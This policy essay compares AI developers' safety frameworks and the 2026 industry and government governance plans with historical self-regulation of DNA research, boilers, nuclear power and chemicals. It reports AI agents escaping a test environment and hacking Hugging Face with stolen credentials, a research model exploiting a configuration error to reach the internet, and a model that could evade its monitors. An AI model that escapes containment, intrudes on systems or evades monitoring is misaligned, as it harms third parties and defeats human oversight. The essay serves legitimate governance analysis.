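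Having two documents is a sensible way to deal with several overlapping laws, but it also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document it offers as proof of compliance. A regulator might still hold the company to the other document, especially if the company made misleading claims about it, but the case would be harder. SB 53 has therefore made it a legal duty to have a framework and be truthful about it, while leaving the strictness of the framework mostly up to the company.

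### California sues OpenAI

The biggest legal case so far began with a testing accident in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it.

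California opened an investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported for the Associated Press that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. This objection has some merit, since Liu notes that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests in the same month.

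The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still come into the case. But the older laws help the state because they let a judge order a company to change what it does, which matters more to OpenAI than a $1 million fine. OpenAI also can't escape a nuisance claim by editing its framework, because the claim depends on the danger to the public, not on the company's promises.

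The claim that OpenAI misled people does depend on its promises. The state argues that the company assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. If that argument succeeds, it will give companies more reason to keep their safety promises, but also give their lawyers more reason to recommend making fewer.

### How the promise to pause disappeared

Anthropic's policy always contained an exception to the pause commitment. Williams and Freund trace how it grew.

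| Version | Would Anthropic pause? | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, September 2023 | Yes, if safeguards weren't ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2, October 2024 | Yes, if safeguards weren't ready | A rival had passed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3, February 2026 | No commitment | None needed |

The exception in version 1 was so narrow that Anthropic could hardly have used it. Under version 2, Anthropic could use it if even one competitor was careless. Anthropic promised that if it relied on this exception, it would press the US government to regulate. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the commitment was firm. Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

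Anthropic had also made smaller changes. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the deadline to six months. Its explanation, that rushing makes tests worse, is reasonable, but it still loosened the rule because it had missed the deadline. In May 2025, the month it first applied Level 3, it narrowed what Level 3 security had to withstand. The exclusion for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state was widened to cover all sophisticated insiders, according to the change log kept by Anthropic (2026).

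Anthropic changed its rule on AI research at an awkward time. Under version 2 of its policy, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but that it was becoming hard to be confident about such judgements. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, that AI can compress two years of progress into one. To its credit, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the policy did not require one.

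Anthropic has also added oversight to its policy. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic has issued eight versions in less than three years, so the policy has a procedure for revision, unlike the NIH Guidelines of 1976. Its main weakness is that Anthropic can revise the policy on its own.

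### Was it honesty or erosion?

Anthropic gives three main reasons for version 3. First, it found the thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that it's high either. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Second, governments did less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company probably couldn't meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers its strictest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

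The underlying problem is free riding. If Anthropic paused and its competitors didn't, it might lose its lead to companies that cared less about safety, and with it the ability to do safety research on the best models. In the worked example, a rival exempt from the rule made following it unprofitable for everyone else. Anthropic now lists its stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to keep its existing Level 3 protections whatever others do, and to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if they cost about the same.

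Two new kinds of document are supposed to make up for the lost commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't have to meet. Anthropic must also publish Risk Reports every three to six months. These cover its public models and any riskier ones it uses internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead with them.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to leave it in place and break it. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The biologists who cloned the rat insulin gene in 1977 had a similar reason not to report themselves. But Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable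 risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They point out that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

Williams and Freund acknowledge that some people lost trust in Anthropic because of the change. These critics say the company made its old commitment look more binding than it was, which gives them less reason to believe its new commitments. Others argue that the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

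Version 3 fits the definition of erosion. Anthropic loosened its rule because following it would have been costly, and doesn't argue that the risk has turned out to be smaller. The defence that the commitment was always conditional is only partly convincing, because Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and need a reason to lower them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. This moves the burden of proof to those who want more precautions, as the 1979 change to the NIH rules did, but NIH had reassuring evidence by then.

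Still, the written policy is a poor guide to what Anthropic does. Version 3 removed all references to cyber operations without explanation. Less than two months later, the company gave up potential sales by restricting Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

### What other companies changed

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3, OpenAI had changed its safety framework to take competitors' releases into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas previously it would not release anything above "medium". This slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Even so, the new clause meant that OpenAI could lower its standards if another company acted recklessly.

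OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, arguing that it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. Other parts of the framework improved, and it now addressed the danger that a model might act against the company while staff were using it internally. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", partly because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

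Google DeepMind did the opposite on persuasion, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. But earlier that year it had warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on other companies adopting similar ones. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk the company couldn't reduce. The promise applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that gave terrorists no more help than a rival's product might not be covered.

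All four companies therefore found a way to take their competitors into account, in different years and with different wording. This makes it less likely that the character of one company or its chief executive caused the weakening. It looks more like the ordinary effect of competition on a rule that doesn't bind everyone.

### Do companies do what they promise?

The most systematic study covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, for example, to have outsiders test their models, to protect model weights, and to report what their models could and couldn't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues from Brown, Harvard and Stanford divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators.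 They then looked for evidence of compliance in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst by far on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

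These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft, and some of the 16 mostly don't develop their own models. The commitments required public reporting on only one of the eight topics. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because a company that scored well might have done the same without them. But for about half of the promises to the White House, public information in 2024 wasn't enough to confirm that companies had kept them.

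The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 Asilomar principles and also campaigns for stricter rules, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, outside experts assessed seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans. Such grades depend heavily on what the graders think a good plan is, so they are more useful for comparing companies than for judging any one of them.

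Anthropic's Risk Reports could give outsiders more information, but Williams and Freund point out that they still depend largely on self-reporting. The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to leave out of the public version. Once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. The policy requires an outside review of a report itself only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a lot from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review in other cases.

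When version 3 came out, Anthropic said none of its models required an outside review yet, but it was already running pilots. It argues that wider review isn't feasible because there are no well-established organisations to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create some by promising to work with them. Until that happens, the Risk Reports are closer to the self-assessments of Responsible Care than to INPO's inspections.

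### Did OpenAI pause because of its framework?

In August 2026 OpenAI seemed to put its biggest project on hold for safety, something Anthropic had stopped promising to do. News reports such as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* described it this way, but OpenAI's own documents support only part of that account. If a framework caused the pause, it would be good evidence that frameworks can still restrain a company when restraint is expensive.

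On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. The pause follows from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if the company has no plans to release it. But in 2025 AI Lab Watch noted that the framework didn't yet specify those safeguards, so OpenAI was to some extent deciding what the rule required as it applied it.

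OpenAI disclosed the larger pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It had also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, on a different model, and that run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, and said its new approach "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. The framework may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI did not present the pause as a requirement of the framework.

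The break-in probably mattered more. Right after it, and before the finding about Astra, OpenAI stopped some research in which models could run code or reach the internet. Similarly, a visible accident did more than any document to bring about the boiler laws in Massachusetts and Ohio.

Whatever the cause, the slowdown was costly. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored, and acknowledged expensive delays to research. Liu points out that investors were already disappointed with its revenue growth. Anthropic had argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind, yet OpenAI paused alone and began releasing Astra the following month. But a two-week pause is much easier to survive than the open-ended one Anthropic's old policy could have required. The biologists of 1974 and the flu researchers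 of 2012 also kept to pauses they expected to be short.

Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. Some online commenters whom Liu quotes asked what evidence users had that the new safeguards worked. Others suspected marketing, or feared that companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite its framework, which outsiders might have used to judge the pause.

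The new safeguards soon failed at least once. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had resumed training by late October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access. As in August, OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart.

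## How do AI safety norms compare with the cases that lasted?

OpenAI paused and resumed training on its own judgement, but between July and December 2026, AI companies, the White House and King Charles backed several plans to hold developers to the same standards. None of these plans yet lets anyone stop a company that ignores it.

### A regulator like Wall Street's

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a standards body for AI. It would test the most capable models before release, and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes as an industry-funded watchdog under government oversight.

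FINRA gets its force from the law. Nearly every American securities firm that deals with the public has to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm can no longer legally do business with the public. Members therefore can't avoid a penalty by resigning and still do that business, as members of a voluntary association could. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

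OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a similar body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). The three companies decided to go ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

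Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The founders have not said how it would enforce them. They could let it expel members, but an expelled company could keep selling its models. The Authority would therefore look like FINRA without the compulsory membership or government-approved rules that make FINRA effective. Government supervision might also have reduced the antitrust risk of agreeing to slow down.

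Smaller competitors have reason to worry about who writes the standards. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accepts that AI needs guardrails but accuses the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. John Parker made a similar complaint about the boiler code in 1914. FINRA at least has to write rules that satisfy an agency that doesn't compete with FINRA's members.

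### Promises to the White House and the King

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give safety staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They also promised to bring in outside auditors and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it.

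The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since put some pressure on the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told them to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene its board committee.

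These deadlines are still voluntary, and the auditors have no set date by which they must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The "critical areas" that the controls must cover are not yet fully defined (IT之家, 2026, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*). Each company also writes its own internal standards, which is the weakness of California's SB 53.

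An internal team may achieve little if executives can overrule it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. The BART engineers also worked inside the organisation they were trying to warn. The board committee could help if safety staff can go to it directly, but the published deadlines don't require this access.

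The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, require even less of companies. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. The ten principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, with humans responsible for the most consequential decisions (The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026)). It isn't clear who has signed them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes those companies as participants in the discussions. The foundation, which ran the talks, says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Like the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017,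 they contain little that a company could clearly be shown to have broken.

### A limit on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, is more ambitious. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

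OpenAI suggests using perplexity to decide where a model stands. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens.

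OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure, perplexity, the week before and published the company's figures, even though they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. An employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers (both quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

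Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used.

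| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

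Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity alone, but they don't defeat the proposal, because Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements. Two competitors have also now published data that AI companies rarely share. Enforcement is the harder problem. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

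### How AI scores on the six conditions

The table grades AI and four older schemes on the six conditions for a lasting norm. It shows the older schemes roughly as they were in their first decade, though the chemicals column also includes later certification. The AI column covers the companies' own frameworks and the 2026 plans as they stood in early December.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Boilers | Nuclear power | Chemicals | AI |
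| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible hazard | Weak: nobody had been hurt | Strong: explosions killed many people | Strong: Three Mile Island | Strong: Bhopal | Partial: real break-ins, but the worst harms are forecasts |
| Few actors or full coverage | Partial: companies could opt out | Partial: states passed laws one by one | Strong: every utility joined | Weak: most firms stayed out | Partial: few leading developers, but rivals abroad |
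| Checkable compliance | Weak: NIH relied on self-reporting | Strong: stamps and inspections | Strong: regular inspections by peers | Weak: firms assessed themselves | Weak: companies choose what to disclose |
| Gatekeeper with sanctions | Strong: NIH controlled grants | Strong: states could shut boilers down | Strong: the insurer required membership | Weak: no expulsions for falling short | Weak: developers need nobody's approval |
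| Backstop | Strong: bills in Congress from 1977 | Strong: states were already writing rules | Strong: the NRC could close a plant | Partial: regulators did not enforce the codes | Partial: EU fines and state lawsuits, but no federal law |
| Procedure for revision | Partial: none until the end of 1978 | Strong: committees updated the code | Partial: executives reviewed INPO after five years | Partial: outside certification came only in 2005 | Partial: frequent changes, but each company makes its own |

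These grades involve judgement. A stricter grader might call AI's coverage weak, and a strong backstop is easier to recognise once a norm has survived. Adding up the grades would be a mistake, since nobody knows how much each condition matters.

The AI industry most closely resembles the chemical industry. In both, companies mostly report on their own performance and can break a promise without losing permission to operate. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, failed to reduce its members' pollution even after the Bhopal disaster. A serious AI accident might therefore lead companies to promise more without producing effective norms.

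The Joint Commitment could also repeat the chemical industry's experience with outside auditors, who certified management systems without any clear effect on emissions or accidents. A safety team, internal standards and a board committee are parts of a management system too. Auditors would have a better chance of changing conduct if they tested the models and published the results, but the companies have promised only to hire auditors.

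The recombinant DNA rules are a more hopeful comparison, because they lasted despite an uncertain danger and poor checks. Biologists had a funder they couldn't easily do without, which AI developers lack. A large customer could fill that role for AI by refusing to buy models without a certificate from an approved auditor, as StarKist did for tuna. So could Nvidia, which sells chips to many AI developers. But the Joint Commitment deals with each company's own controls, and Nvidia seems unlikely to volunteer, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called it irresponsible to warn that AI could destroy humanity.

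### Is AI too different for the comparison?

AI changes much faster than boilers did. A company could replace a model before its auditor finishes assessing it. The older cases are still relevant, though, because gene splicing also moved quickly in the 1970s, and NIH kept its rules in use by revising them. Faster change makes a good revision procedure more important.

Foreign competition is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear power, because American utilities did not lose customers to less careful ones overseas. All six companies in the Joint Commitment are American. A developer abroad can offer its models over the internet or let people download them without meeting the American deadlines. The physicists of 1939 also failed because of one laboratory abroad, and the Harvard insulin group went to England to escape American rules. Governments can partly address this by regulating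 what companies sell in their markets, as the EU does with American AI companies, but that would not stop people from running a foreign model they had already downloaded.

The danger is also harder to measure. An inspector can compare a boiler's pressure with the pressure it was built to withstand, but Kaplan's figures show that AI companies can disagree even about which of two models is more capable. The danger depends on how a model behaves and who uses it, as well as on how capable it is. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. The biologists' situation was closer to that of AI companies, because at first they could only guess which experiments were dangerous. They wrote rules anyway, then relaxed them as evidence came in. AI companies could do the same, although safety results carry over less reliably from one model to the next than they did for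 a laboratory strain of bacteria.

AI has few outside inspectors. INPO could borrow inspectors from utilities that barely competed with one another. AI companies compete much harder and have secrets to protect, so they are unlikely to let a rival's engineers examine their models. Trump has argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex systems. That may be true today, but the shortage may not be permanent. The National Board commissioned hundreds of boiler inspectors in its first five years, when state laws gave them steady work. AI auditors might multiply in the same way if developers had to use them.

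### Who should write the rules?

The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *We've Been Here Before* that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust, and that technologies need wide public involvement and regular reviews. They think the usual account of Asilomar gives scientists too much credit. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the residents' board went beyond NIH's rules by calling for a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The city then became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which is good evidence that outside oversight need not drive an industry away.

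Aidinoff and Kaiser argue persuasively that outsiders are needed, but the Cambridge case doesn't show that outsiders would have written better technical rules, since the board kept most of what the biologists had proposed. Research on human subjects is a stronger example for their argument. Researchers had not produced an adequate safeguard themselves, so after revelations of abuse, including a long-running study of syphilis in Black men in Alabama, Congress passed a law in 1974 that required local review boards for federally funded research. Each board had to include at least one member to represent concerns from outside science.

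Aidinoff and Kaiser don't treat government control as automatically safe either. They describe how officials used nuclear secrecy after the war to silence critics, though it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs. A government that controlled access to AI could also keep out independent researchers or punish a company for political reasons. Public rules and a right of appeal would reduce those risks.

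Supporters of industry-led standards include Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. His *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) calls the agreement a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. The best argument for industry-led standards is that developers understand their systems better than legislators do. Engineers and anaesthetists were able to write useful standards for the same reason. But states and insurers enforced the boiler code, and the anaesthetists' hospitals paid for their own accidents. These examples support letting practitioners draft standards, but not letting them decide whether to comply.

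Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies can reduce the risks. LaCasse reports that in early December Bill Gates sent Congress a seven-part proposal that would require safety disclosures and set up a standalone regulator for major developers. The historical cases support them on enforcement, especially for companies that don't want to comply. Congress may still do nothing, since it is deadlocked and Trump opposes legislation, although Democrats will lead the new Congress in January. A serious bill could strengthen voluntary norms even if it never passed, just as the failed bills of 1977 helped persuade biologists to defend the NIH Guidelines.

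Opponents of early regulation fear that a law would make the wrong practice compulsory. Kaplan's criticism of perplexity shows how this could happen. If Congress had passed a law limiting pretraining loss, companies might have relied more on the training method that Kaplan considers riskier, and Congress would have had to amend the law to correct the mistake. House Speaker Mike Johnson has already called the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, partly because the technology has advanced. The computer scientists who rejected software licensing in 1999 had a similar worry about tests that could not provide as much safety as promised.

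This is a good reason to keep technical limits out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute at all. A duty to admit inspectors or report accidents would not become obsolete with the next model. South Carolina's boiler law requires inspections but leaves the construction rules to engineers. An AI law could likewise require developers to join a standards body and let that body update its tests, subject to a government agency's approval. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rule changes in this way.
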